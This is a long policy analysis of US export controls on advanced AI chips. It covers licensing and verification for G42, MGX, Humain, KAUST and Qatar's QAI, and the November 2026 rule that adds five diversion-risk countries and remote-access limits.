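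Judging by public information, verification is the weakest part of the arrangement. The main safeguards are a contract whose text outsiders haven't seen, a tracking system that G42 promised to develop, and the company's own statements about Huawei. The rule does not summarize what BIS verified before it waived the licenses. US officials may have inspected G42's data centers and audited its customers, but classified or confidential checks would not appear in the Federal Register.

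Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets BIS as suggesting that its export control officer in the UAE and its work with Emirati authorities reduce the risk of diversion. Neither safeguard is well suited to G42, because the transaction of concern there may be a cloud contract rather than a shipment.

A reasonable compromise would have been to make the license waiver depend on published conditions, such as quarterly inventories, independent audits of customers and a ban on renting to Chinese-owned companies. BIS had already designed similar conditions for validated end users. Because the waiver has an expiry date, Washington has another chance to ask for these terms, though so far BIS has publicly asked only that G42 become American.

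### The Trump family's business with Emirati investors

The other objection concerns motives. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for a 49 percent stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. In his financial disclosure for 2025, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

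MGX, the state-backed investment firm in the July rule, is separately connected to World Liberty. It used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says the deal was a major source of business for the new currency. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the rule "corrupt" and said that the same Emirati royal was behind both G42 and MGX. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

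The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. His answer did not cover conversations held by the White House officials whom the Emiratis lobbied directly. He called the rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced it, but a regulation would be unlikely to mention them even if they had.

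The timing doesn't show whether the payment influenced the approvals. Emirati officials were lobbying for chips before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration had already licensed some to Microsoft, and the war with Iran is an obvious reason for an upgrade in July 2026. The Trump administration also kept G42 out of the first approvals in 2025, nine months after Sheikh Tahnoon's group agreed to buy its stake, which doesn't look like a simple purchase of access. But the president's family received a large sum from a man whose company then gained unlimited access to a controlled product. Even if nobody traded one for the other, officials reviewing G42 would have known about the payment.

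BIS's promise of favorable review for MGX is the hardest part of the rule to explain on security grounds. BIS did not say why an investment firm needed servers, what checks MGX had passed or why no other unlisted company received the same promise. Morgan Lewis notes that the promise appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule and authorizes no shipments, so MGX still has to apply each time. BIS could have reviewed those applications favorably without announcing it, so the announcement mainly helps MGX, which can show lenders and suppliers that Washington expects to approve its orders.

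## Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states

American officials have worried less about chips being resold from Saudi Arabia than about who uses them there. A Chinese researcher with a login to a Saudi computing cluster can train a model on it without any chips leaving the kingdom. Saudi institutions have worked with Chinese researchers, invested in Chinese technology and let Huawei sell cloud services while asking Washington for Nvidia's best products. Since 2025, the kingdom has run much of its AI buildout through one state company, Humain, which has a US license but wants many times more chips than the license covers.

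### KAUST and its Chinese partners

According to Data Center Dynamics, the Financial Times reported in 2023 that the Saudi government had acquired at least 3,000 H100s through King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), the kingdom's leading research university. The chips, worth about $120 million at around $40,000 each, were due by the end of that year. KAUST already owned at least 200 A100s and was building Shaheen III, a supercomputer with 700 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper units, each combining an H100-class chip with a CPU.

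The 3,000 figure is for chips bought, some of which may have arrived late or not at all. Any that had not shipped when the 2023 license requirement took effect would have needed BIS's approval. Nothing about the order suggested resale. In eight-chip servers, 3,000 H100s need about 5 megawatts including cooling, which is plausible for a university that was building a supercomputer anyway.

KAUST's research partners caused more concern. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at the university, launched an Arabic-focused language model called AceGPT with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, according to OODA Loop's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*. The Financial Times report it summarizes, by Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023), described fears inside KAUST that the university could lose access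 to American chips because of such ties. These fears reflect how people at KAUST judged attitudes in Washington, not a US finding against the university.

Partners can develop a model together without sharing chips, because one may contribute only code or text. If the Chinese partners did use KAUST's machines, US rules probably allowed it at the time, since they did not clearly restrict remote use. KAUST was therefore risking its future licenses more than a penalty.

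A partner would also have needed only a small part of the cluster. Data Center Dynamics reports that the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute trained its open model, Falcon, on 384 A100s. Measured by TPP, that is equivalent to about 120 H100s, or 4 percent of KAUST's order. An administrator who looked only at total usage could easily have missed a project of that size.

Soon after becoming KAUST's president, Edward Byrne signaled that the university would put American technology first and cut ties with China if they jeopardized access to US chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. Because the promise is conditional, existing collaborations can continue until Washington objects to them, and it can object only to those it knows about.

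### Chinese suppliers and investments

Amit Midha, the chief executive of Alat, made a similar offer in May 2024. Alat invests in semiconductors and AI with money from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Midha told Bloomberg that the United States had so far asked for manufacturing and supply chains to be kept completely separate from China, and that Alat would end its Chinese partnerships if they worried Washington, according to Tsai and Chen in *Alat fund of Saudi Arabia poised to cut China ties*. Firstpost reported the interview in the context of American concern that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could help Beijing get technology that Chinese firms cannot buy from the United States.

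The Lenovo research center and the state-linked investment in a Chinese rival of OpenAI suggest that the kingdom didn't plan to give up Chinese partners before anyone asked it to. The investment itself doesn't give the Chinese developer any chips, but a shareholder that also controls data centers could supply computing power, which is the developer's biggest need, as well as cash. There is no public evidence of this. A license could rule it out by treating Chinese companies in which the Saudi state has invested like any other Chinese customer.

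Informed Comment (2023), a commentary blog on Middle Eastern affairs, wrote that Riyadh had allowed Huawei's cloud arm to create a data center in Saudi Arabia to support government services and Arabic language models. It also suggested that the license requirement of August 2023 was probably a response to the Gulf governments' relaxed attitude to China. BIS later said it was worried about countries with AI ties to China, which fits that guess.

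As with G42, the danger comes from overlap, for instance if a ministry runs some work on Huawei's cloud and some on Nvidia servers and lets the same contractors manage both.

### Humain's orders and its first license

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman and Tareq Amin, a former telecoms executive, as chief executive. Humain was set up to streamline the kingdom's data center projects, buy the hardware and develop Arabic models, according to Capacity's *Nvidia, AMD ink Saudi AI deals as US eases export curbs*. Nvidia and AMD signed agreements with Humain during President Trump's visit to Riyadh. Each agreement supported a plan for 500 megawatts of computing over five years, and AMD valued its own at up to $10 billion.

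The agreements set off an argument in Washington. According to The Cipher Brief, technology executives liked the investment, while national security hawks in both parties feared that China would gain "backdoor" access to chips and data through the Gulf. Capacity wrote that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule that week made these sales possible. Dropping the rule removed a planned cap, but the 2023 license requirement still applied to Saudi Arabia, and Humain had to wait another six months for its license.

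In that time Humain publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The promise was firmer than KAUST's or Alat's because it didn't depend on an American request. Humain could also keep it more easily than G42 could, because G42 had to remove Huawei hardware already in its data centers. An inspector can check it by looking at the equipment in a new building. But the promise covers only what Humain buys, so Huawei can still sell its own cloud services in Riyadh, and Humain could rent its Nvidia servers to a Chinese company without breaking the promise.

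The United States approved chip sales to Humain in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Humain could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the same amount as G42. Business Recorder put the value at roughly $1 billion. The license covered the computing power of about 133,000 H100s, some 44 times KAUST's order of two years earlier. Because the limit is stated as an equivalent, Humain can presumably fill part of it with AMD chips.

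The first Nvidia shipment arrived before the end of 2025, and Amin said his team would try to have everything running by the new year, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. During the 2026 LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 systems, which already had government and business users. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) adds that Humain's AMD systems were also live and had customers "in the Kingdom and beyond".

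Humain's plans are far larger than its license:

| Plan or approval | Chips | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| First phase with Nvidia, May 2025 | 18,000 Blackwell chips | Announced before Humain had a license |
| US license, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | Approved |
| Expanded Nvidia partnership, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 over three years | Plan, partly for data centers in the United States |
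| Amazon's AI zone in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 | Plan; Amazon would run it |
| Nvidia agreement, October 2026 | About 27,000 | 6,000 from late 2026; the rest subject to final agreements |

The plans overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. Chips for Humain's American data centers need no export license. Even so, the license covers less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips.

In February 2026, Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gave a lower estimate of 400,000 chips over four years. It quoted Amit Jain, chief executive of the California company Luma AI, as saying that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone". Luma had just raised $900 million in a round led by Humain and was about to start using Saudi computing power. Jain was right that Washington had become willing to approve Saudi orders, but Humain still had permission for less than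 a tenth of the chips it expected to need.

Humain may soon need approval for more chips because of its October 2026 agreement with Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the agreement begins with 14 megawatts of B300 systems. About 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would follow from mid-2027, using another 70 megawatts. If BIS counted each Rubin chip as one and a half GB300s, this agreement alone would exceed the 2025 license. BIS may already have approved more chips without announcing it, since it rarely publishes licenses. But on 1 December 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) still gave 35,000 as the figure for Saudi Arabia.

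Humain's need for money may lead it to accept a wider range of customers. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has bought 49 percent of Humain for $2.6 billion, and PIF keeps the other 51 percent, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted there, said one reading of the deal was that Humain was struggling to attract private investors. Amin plans to sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts. A company in that position has a reason to accept a well-paying customer without asking many questions, and Chinese AI developers would pay well for access to chips they can't buy.

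Amin also told EnterpriseAM that he was aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, enough for about 680,000 GB300s. The 35,000 licensed chips need only about 88 megawatts. Unless Washington approves far more chips, most of the planned capacity will be delayed or used for other companies' servers.

### What still needs a license

Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4. It has not received an upgrade like the UAE's, and it has no list of recipients that can buy AI chips without a license. Every sale of data center AI chips to a Saudi buyer therefore still needs a license, including sales to Humain, KAUST and government ministries. A Saudi owner generally also needs a license to transfer servers containing these chips to another company inside the kingdom.

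The November 2026 rule kept this in place. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 when it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule. For the five countries the rule added, including Malaysia, BIS wrote an exclusion for buyers with American parent companies, but the exclusion does not seem to cover Saudi Arabia. Amazon can apparently ship AI chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur without a license but needs one for Riyadh.

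This is hard to justify by risk, since an American cloud company is no more likely to lose track of its servers in Riyadh than in Kuala Lumpur. The difference probably arose because the Saudi requirement comes from the old missile lists and BIS wrote the exclusion only for the countries it was adding. Washington may also want to keep the licenses as a bargaining tool.

Saudi operators also can't avoid repeated license applications by getting a site approved in advance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the validated end-user authorization for data centers among the provisions that BIS removed. Humain must therefore negotiate each license separately, which at least gives BIS a regular chance to ask who has been using the earlier chips.

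### Checking who uses the chips

An inspector who finds all 35,000 chips in Riyadh won't know whether a company in Shenzhen has used them remotely. The operator can find out from its records of each customer's account, the number of chips assigned to it and the hours they ran. BIS could request those records and details of who owns each customer, then investigate the customers that use the most computing power.

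The November 2026 rule gives BIS a legal basis for part of this. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. That is about 750 H100s or 200 GB300s, roughly 0.6 percent of Humain's license. The capacity can be in one data center or several linked ones, and access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Humain would itself need BIS's authorization to start serving Chinese companies above that level with chips it already had.

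Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers using remote access to train models that are then supplied to Chinese entities. Without this provision, a Saudi company could have trained a model itself and then given it to a Chinese entity.

The rule works best against a large commercial contract, which is probably the most valuable thing a Chinese developer could get from Humain. It works less well against a university. The 384 A100s used for Falcon total about 2 million TPP, a sixth of the threshold, so a research partnership of that size would not need a license. Law firms also describe the covered users differently. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and Jones Day to "entities", and a Chinese university is clearly an entity but may not be a company.

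Restrictions on Chinese companies are weakest when researchers move abroad, because a Chinese researcher employed by a Saudi lab is not a Chinese company, even if they later take knowledge back to China. Martin Chorzempa, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told DW in May 2025 that one of the most interesting questions was whether talented Chinese AI researchers could get access to chips by working in the Middle East. Screening by nationality would work poorly, because it would shut out many researchers with no link to the Chinese state and miss a Saudi citizen working for a Chinese company. It would be better to ask users about their other employers, their funding and any promise to share results. Joint appointments at Chinese universities are often public, so an inspector could verify some of the answers.

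The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rentals, and then issued the rule without one. A court might narrow the rule. Limits that Humain accepted as a condition of its license would have a firmer legal basis, because BIS can attach conditions to chip sales, whatever its power over cloud services.

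It is unclear from the published terms whether Humain accepted any such limits. When the Commerce Department announced the approval and its security and reporting requirements in November 2025, it added only that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the details may not have been settled by then. People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that the terms were meant to prevent diversion to adversary nations, but declined to describe specific conditions.

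The clearest official hint about Humain's terms came a year later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement described security requirements for "physical and remote access" and for checking customers' identities. According to the announcement, earlier deals in the region had similar requirements. Those deals must include Saudi Arabia's or the UAE's, and probably both. Humain's terms therefore very likely address remote use in some way, but outsiders can't tell how many Chinese users they allow, who audits the records or what happens after a violation.

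Humain's customer list is somewhat reassuring, because 50 of the 84 megawatts in its October agreement are for a single American client. The other 34 megawatts, or about 12,000 chips, are for Humain Cloud, which serves AI companies, government bodies and businesses. BIS would learn most by reading the customer records for this part of the project.

### Qatar

Qatar got its large approval last, on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. QAI's share alone is nearly three times the number of chips in Humain's first license.

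The department's promise to authorize exports is not itself a license. Qatar is in D:4 like Saudi Arabia, so suppliers will presumably still apply for individual shipments, and BIS could slow or stop them if QAI broke the terms. The department said BIS would continually monitor compliance.

Three hundred thousand GB300s would need about 750 megawatts of power. If chips arrive much faster than the data centers meant to hold them are built, BIS will have an early reason to ask where the extra chips are. The department valued the deal at "tens of billions of dollars", but 300,000 chips at the price Business Recorder reported for Humain's would cost under $9 billion. The larger figure probably includes complete servers and newer chips that would each cost more and need more power.

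The arrangement came with political commitments. Qatar's minister of state for foreign trade signed an AI partnership with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during annual bilateral talks, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*. Qatar had joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative, in January. On 15 November, it took part in a declaration that called for closer cooperation to protect sensitive technology. These commitments give Washington a friendly government to contact if something goes wrong, but they don't replace checks on QAI's customers.

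### Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

The three smaller markets are in D:4, like Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so even one H100 for a data center in Muscat or Kuwait City requires a license. Sending a server there from Doha or Riyadh also requires one.

The Commerce Department's two Gulf announcements, of November 2025 and November 2026, cover only the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A buyer in Kuwait, Bahrain or Oman would have to negotiate its own terms, probably for a much smaller order. A small cluster needs less scrutiny for resale, but remote use could still matter, since 750 H100s would fit in a modest data center. The five US prosecutions in EconoTimes' round-up provide no evidence of chips leaving through these three countries.

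## How the November 2026 rule designates diversion-risk countries

On 19 November 2026, BIS added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where AI chips need a US license. It chose these five because it thought chips were being diverted from them, not because they were on an old list drawn up for missiles or arms embargoes. Before that date, a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could order thousands of H100s without a license, while a company in Oman needed one to buy a single H100.

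### What BIS enforced before the rule

From May 2025, the EAR contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. In practice, sellers followed the 2023 rules, which required a license to ship to about 40 countries, by Legal 500's count, and to sell to companies covered by the headquarters rule anywhere in the world. In July 2026, BIS began enforcing the worldwide requirement, but only in the UAE.

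BIS issued three guidance documents on 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the first warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere would probably break US rules. The second reminded sellers that they might need a license if they knew their chips would train AI models for companies from China, Russia or other arms-embargoed countries. The third listed warning signs and the checks BIS expected sellers to make. None of them extended the license requirement to more countries, so buyers in Thailand, for example, could order as before.

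The Diffusion Rule's legal status was confusing even for specialists. Crowell & Moring told its clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" it, although the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had also written some earlier BIS guidance into the EAR, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether those parts still applied.

The confusion mattered most for Chinese companies with subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported doubts over whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The Jakarta Post (2026) traced the opening to the May 2025 announcement. BIS issued new guidance on 31 May 2026, and a spokesperson said that it clarified requirements "in place since 2023". This is true of the headquarters rule, which already covered such subsidiaries.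 But BIS had to restate the rule after two and a half years, which suggests that it probably had not been enforcing it very hard.

In November, BIS claimed that the headquarters rule had always covered any sale in which a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser, or the remote user of more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim as a ban on rentals that had supposedly existed unnoticed since 2023.

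### The formal rescission

The new rule removed from the EAR the worldwide license requirement, the country tiers, the caps, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS kept an exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips.

With the worldwide requirement gone, BIS went back to its 2023 formula, which covers countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those also in A:5 or A:6. That formula would have exempted the UAE, which had moved to A:5 in July, so BIS named the UAE separately. It then added the five new countries, bringing the total to about 45. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

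### How a country gets onto the list

In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In the explanation that follows, it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, because a risk could be above normal and still be acceptable. BIS does not appear to have published a threshold for either.

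It also isn't clear what BIS means by risk. It could mean the share of a country's chips that smugglers take or the total number they take. A country that lost 500 of its 1,000 chips would be riskier by share than one that lost 10,000 of 200,000, but much less risky by number. The five countries are all sizeable markets or hubs, which suggests but doesn't prove that BIS had the number in mind.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Commerce could list a country without consulting the State Department. The Defense Department has no formal say.

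Once a country is listed, shipments to it and transfers inside it require a license, so a Kuala Lumpur distributor now needs permission to sell a server to a company across town. BIS decides each application case by case, and an honest Indonesian company can lose a sale because of its government's record. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.

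Buyers with American parent companies are exempt in the five countries, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), the reports must cover the parties involved, the equipment's technical specifications and its final destination. BIS will therefore know more about Microsoft's or Amazon's chips in Malaysia than it did when nobody needed a license, although it can no longer refuse them in advance under a worldwide rule, which it never used.

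BIS also threatened governments. It said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat applies to every country, not only the five. BIS has not said what counts as toleration, so it might include investigating slowly or saying, as India did over Shreya, that local companies broke no local law.

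### The same order in six countries

Suppose different buyers, none with a Chinese parent, each order 100 eight-chip H100 servers, the same $25 million order that illustrated the 2023 rule.

| Buyer | License needed before, as enforced? | License needed now? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted Emirati company | Yes | Yes, because BIS names the UAE | Presumption of approval |
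| G42, in the UAE | No, from July 2026 | No, until 6 April 2027 | No application |
| Saudi company, in Riyadh | Yes | Yes, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4 | Presumption of approval |
| Kazakh company, in Astana | Yes | Yes, because Kazakhstan is in D:1 | Presumption of approval |
| Indian company, in Mumbai | No | No, because India is in A:5 | No application |
| Taiwanese company, in Taipei | No | No, because Taiwan is in A:6 | No application |
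| Malaysian company, in Johor | No | Yes, because BIS lists Malaysia | Case by case |
| American cloud company, in Johor | No | No, if the exporter reports the sale | No application |

The Malaysian company went from needing no license to facing a stricter review than the Saudi and Kazakh companies. BIS presumes approval for a buyer in Kazakhstan but applies no presumption to one in Malaysia. The stricter review makes sense if BIS considers Malaysia riskier, and the public cases support that view. But a presumption of approval did not prevent the Gulf delays of 2024, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

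The sale would need a license in all six countries if the buyer had a Chinese parent, or if the seller knew that the buyer would rent all 100 servers to Chinese companies. The rentals would require a license because the servers' combined TPP is about 12.6 million, just over the new 12 million limit on such rentals. That control applies even to Indian and Taiwanese buyers, and to G42 despite its place on the UAE list. A seller to Mumbai or Taipei who doesn't know of such a plan still has to check the customer but doesn't need a license.

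### Why these five

BIS gave the same reason for designating all five countries, which was concern about the unauthorized diversion of advanced computing items to countries and entities of concern. The stated reason includes no evidence of diversion, and BIS seems not to have named a case, company or quantity for any individual country.

Outside sources document an allegation for each of the four Southeast Asian countries, though most of this evidence is still allegation. The buyer in the Super Micro case was in Bangkok, according to Bloomberg's sources, and 50 of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Indonesia. The broker who ordered 2,400 H100s worked in Malaysia. In Singapore, prosecutors had charged three people with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia, and Washington blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries the week after the rule, according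 to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had gone through the region.

Trade figures are weaker evidence. National Law Review's lawyers note that the four countries regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than their economies would suggest. They attribute this mainly to data centers renting computing power to Chinese companies, apparently lawfully, and only partly to smuggling.

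Singapore's numbers are particularly misleading because Nvidia bills many foreign customers there. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. A server billed to Singapore but delivered straight to Mumbai should still not need a license, because the requirement depends on where the server goes.

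Brazil is far from the other four countries, and no well-known smuggling case appears to run through it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that BIS never explains Brazil's inclusion and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the northeastern port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to use a large data center.

If that guess is right, Brazil is on the list because of who will use its data centers, not because chips have gone missing. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, from its new control on rentals, and TikTok's video feed could well qualify. The exemption does not appear to cover the country license requirement, so a Brazilian company would still have to apply to BIS before buying chips for the site. This is an inference from a newsletter's inference, and BIS may also have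 unpublished intelligence about smuggling through Brazil.

### Why India and Taiwan are missing

The public evidence for listing India and Taiwan is stronger than the evidence for listing Brazil. Shreya sent 1,111 servers from India to Russia, and prosecutors in Keelung say that 74 reached China from Taiwan. BIS does not seem to have explained why it left out either country.

Their status as partners in groups A:5 and A:6 can be only part of the explanation. The UAE is also in A:5, yet BIS requires chip licenses there, and it could have named India in the same sentence.

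For India, the destination of the chips may matter more. The rule is mainly about China, and there is much less evidence of chips going from India to China than to Russia. Washington had also punished Shreya two years earlier and may consider the case closed. But Indian law has changed little in ways that would affect another such sale, and India's government defended the trade. India would probably do worse than Singapore on local controls and cooperation, the two things BIS says it considers in license applications.

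The new rule would not have required a license before the Shreya servers reached Mumbai. They came to India from Malaysia, and BIS now controls shipments to Malaysia and sales inside it, but not shipments from Malaysia to an unlisted country such as India. The first required license would still have been for the shipment from India to Russia, and Shreya ignored that requirement.

Taiwan has made more effort. It has brought the Keelung prosecutions and plans controls on AI servers, which Chuang describes as partly meant to stop the island from becoming a transshipment loophole. BIS may have decided to give Taipei time to act. BIS also had a commercial reason not to designate Taiwan, since a license requirement for transfers inside the country could slow the factories that assemble servers for American customers. The exception for chip manufacturing might have covered some of those transfers,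 but probably not all.

Listing Indonesia also partly addresses the Keelung case, since most of the servers that reached China allegedly went through Indonesia. Listing Taiwan would have required a license earlier, when the alleged smugglers bought the servers there.

Singapore's listing shows that cooperation alone does not keep a country off the list. Its police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, and Singapore worked with American officials on an inspection of Megaspeed that June. Its public record of helping Washington is better than that of India, which is not listed. BIS could justify listing Singapore on the grounds that the list measures risk rather than effort, since chips can be diverted through a busy hub that cooperates fully. That reasoning is fair for Singapore, but it makes India's absence harder to explain.

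### How governments and companies reacted

Singapore chose to cooperate. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could help US officials check companies there and already tracked how the chips in its data centers were used. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against businesses that used Singapore to evade those controls. He expected the effect on transshipment to be manageable and was more worried about local companies that need the chips. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

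Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply with the rule, though he was unsure how it would affect their financing. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, so he had good reason to avoid a dispute.

*US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (The Rio Times, 2026) included no statement from the Brazilian government or local buyers a day after the announcement. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) wrote that the rule could affect both the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata incentive program. He also stressed that the measure is not an embargo.

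China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

Companies worried most about delay. Hendrichs told CNA that he expected new projects by companies with Chinese links to slip by months. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said. He thought the rule would also hurt traders who buy servers in Singapore and ship them on, and telecoms companies and research institutes there that want to own their chips. Organizations that rent chips from an American cloud provider should be affected less, which gives American companies an advantage in all five countries.

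### Doubts about enforcement

Critics in Washington mostly complained that the rule came too late. Commerce had promised in May 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centers used by Chinese AI companies. It described the rule as an attempt to show that Commerce was cracking down, after a scandal over Megaspeed that cost Jensen Huang his job as Nvidia's chief executive and reports that the department had ignored smuggling.

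BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher controls. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying that he had been trying not to damage relations with China. Lutnick's support for the rule matters a good deal because the Secretary of Commerce decides which countries to add.

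BIS may also lack the staff to carry out the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) doubts the agency's capacity, and Grunewald and Fist's count of six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia suggests that the doubts are reasonable. BIS now has to review applications for four busy Southeast Asian markets, read monthly reports on American buyers and judge five governments' enforcement. Sellers will have to do much of the checking, but Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) found shortly before the rule came out that Commerce was emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry.

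The new license requirement should help against schemes like Company-1's, because a seller can no longer ship to Bangkok based only on a form. It will help less against buyers in unlisted countries. The American exemption also relies on the seller's checks, and American owners may be dishonest. Greg Lui, for example, allegedly ran his smuggling scheme from the Los Angeles area.

BIS does not appear to have amended the rule since it took effect. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's 3 December summary, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), mentions no changes. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig gives the date as 18 January, which is 60 days after publication but also a federal holiday.
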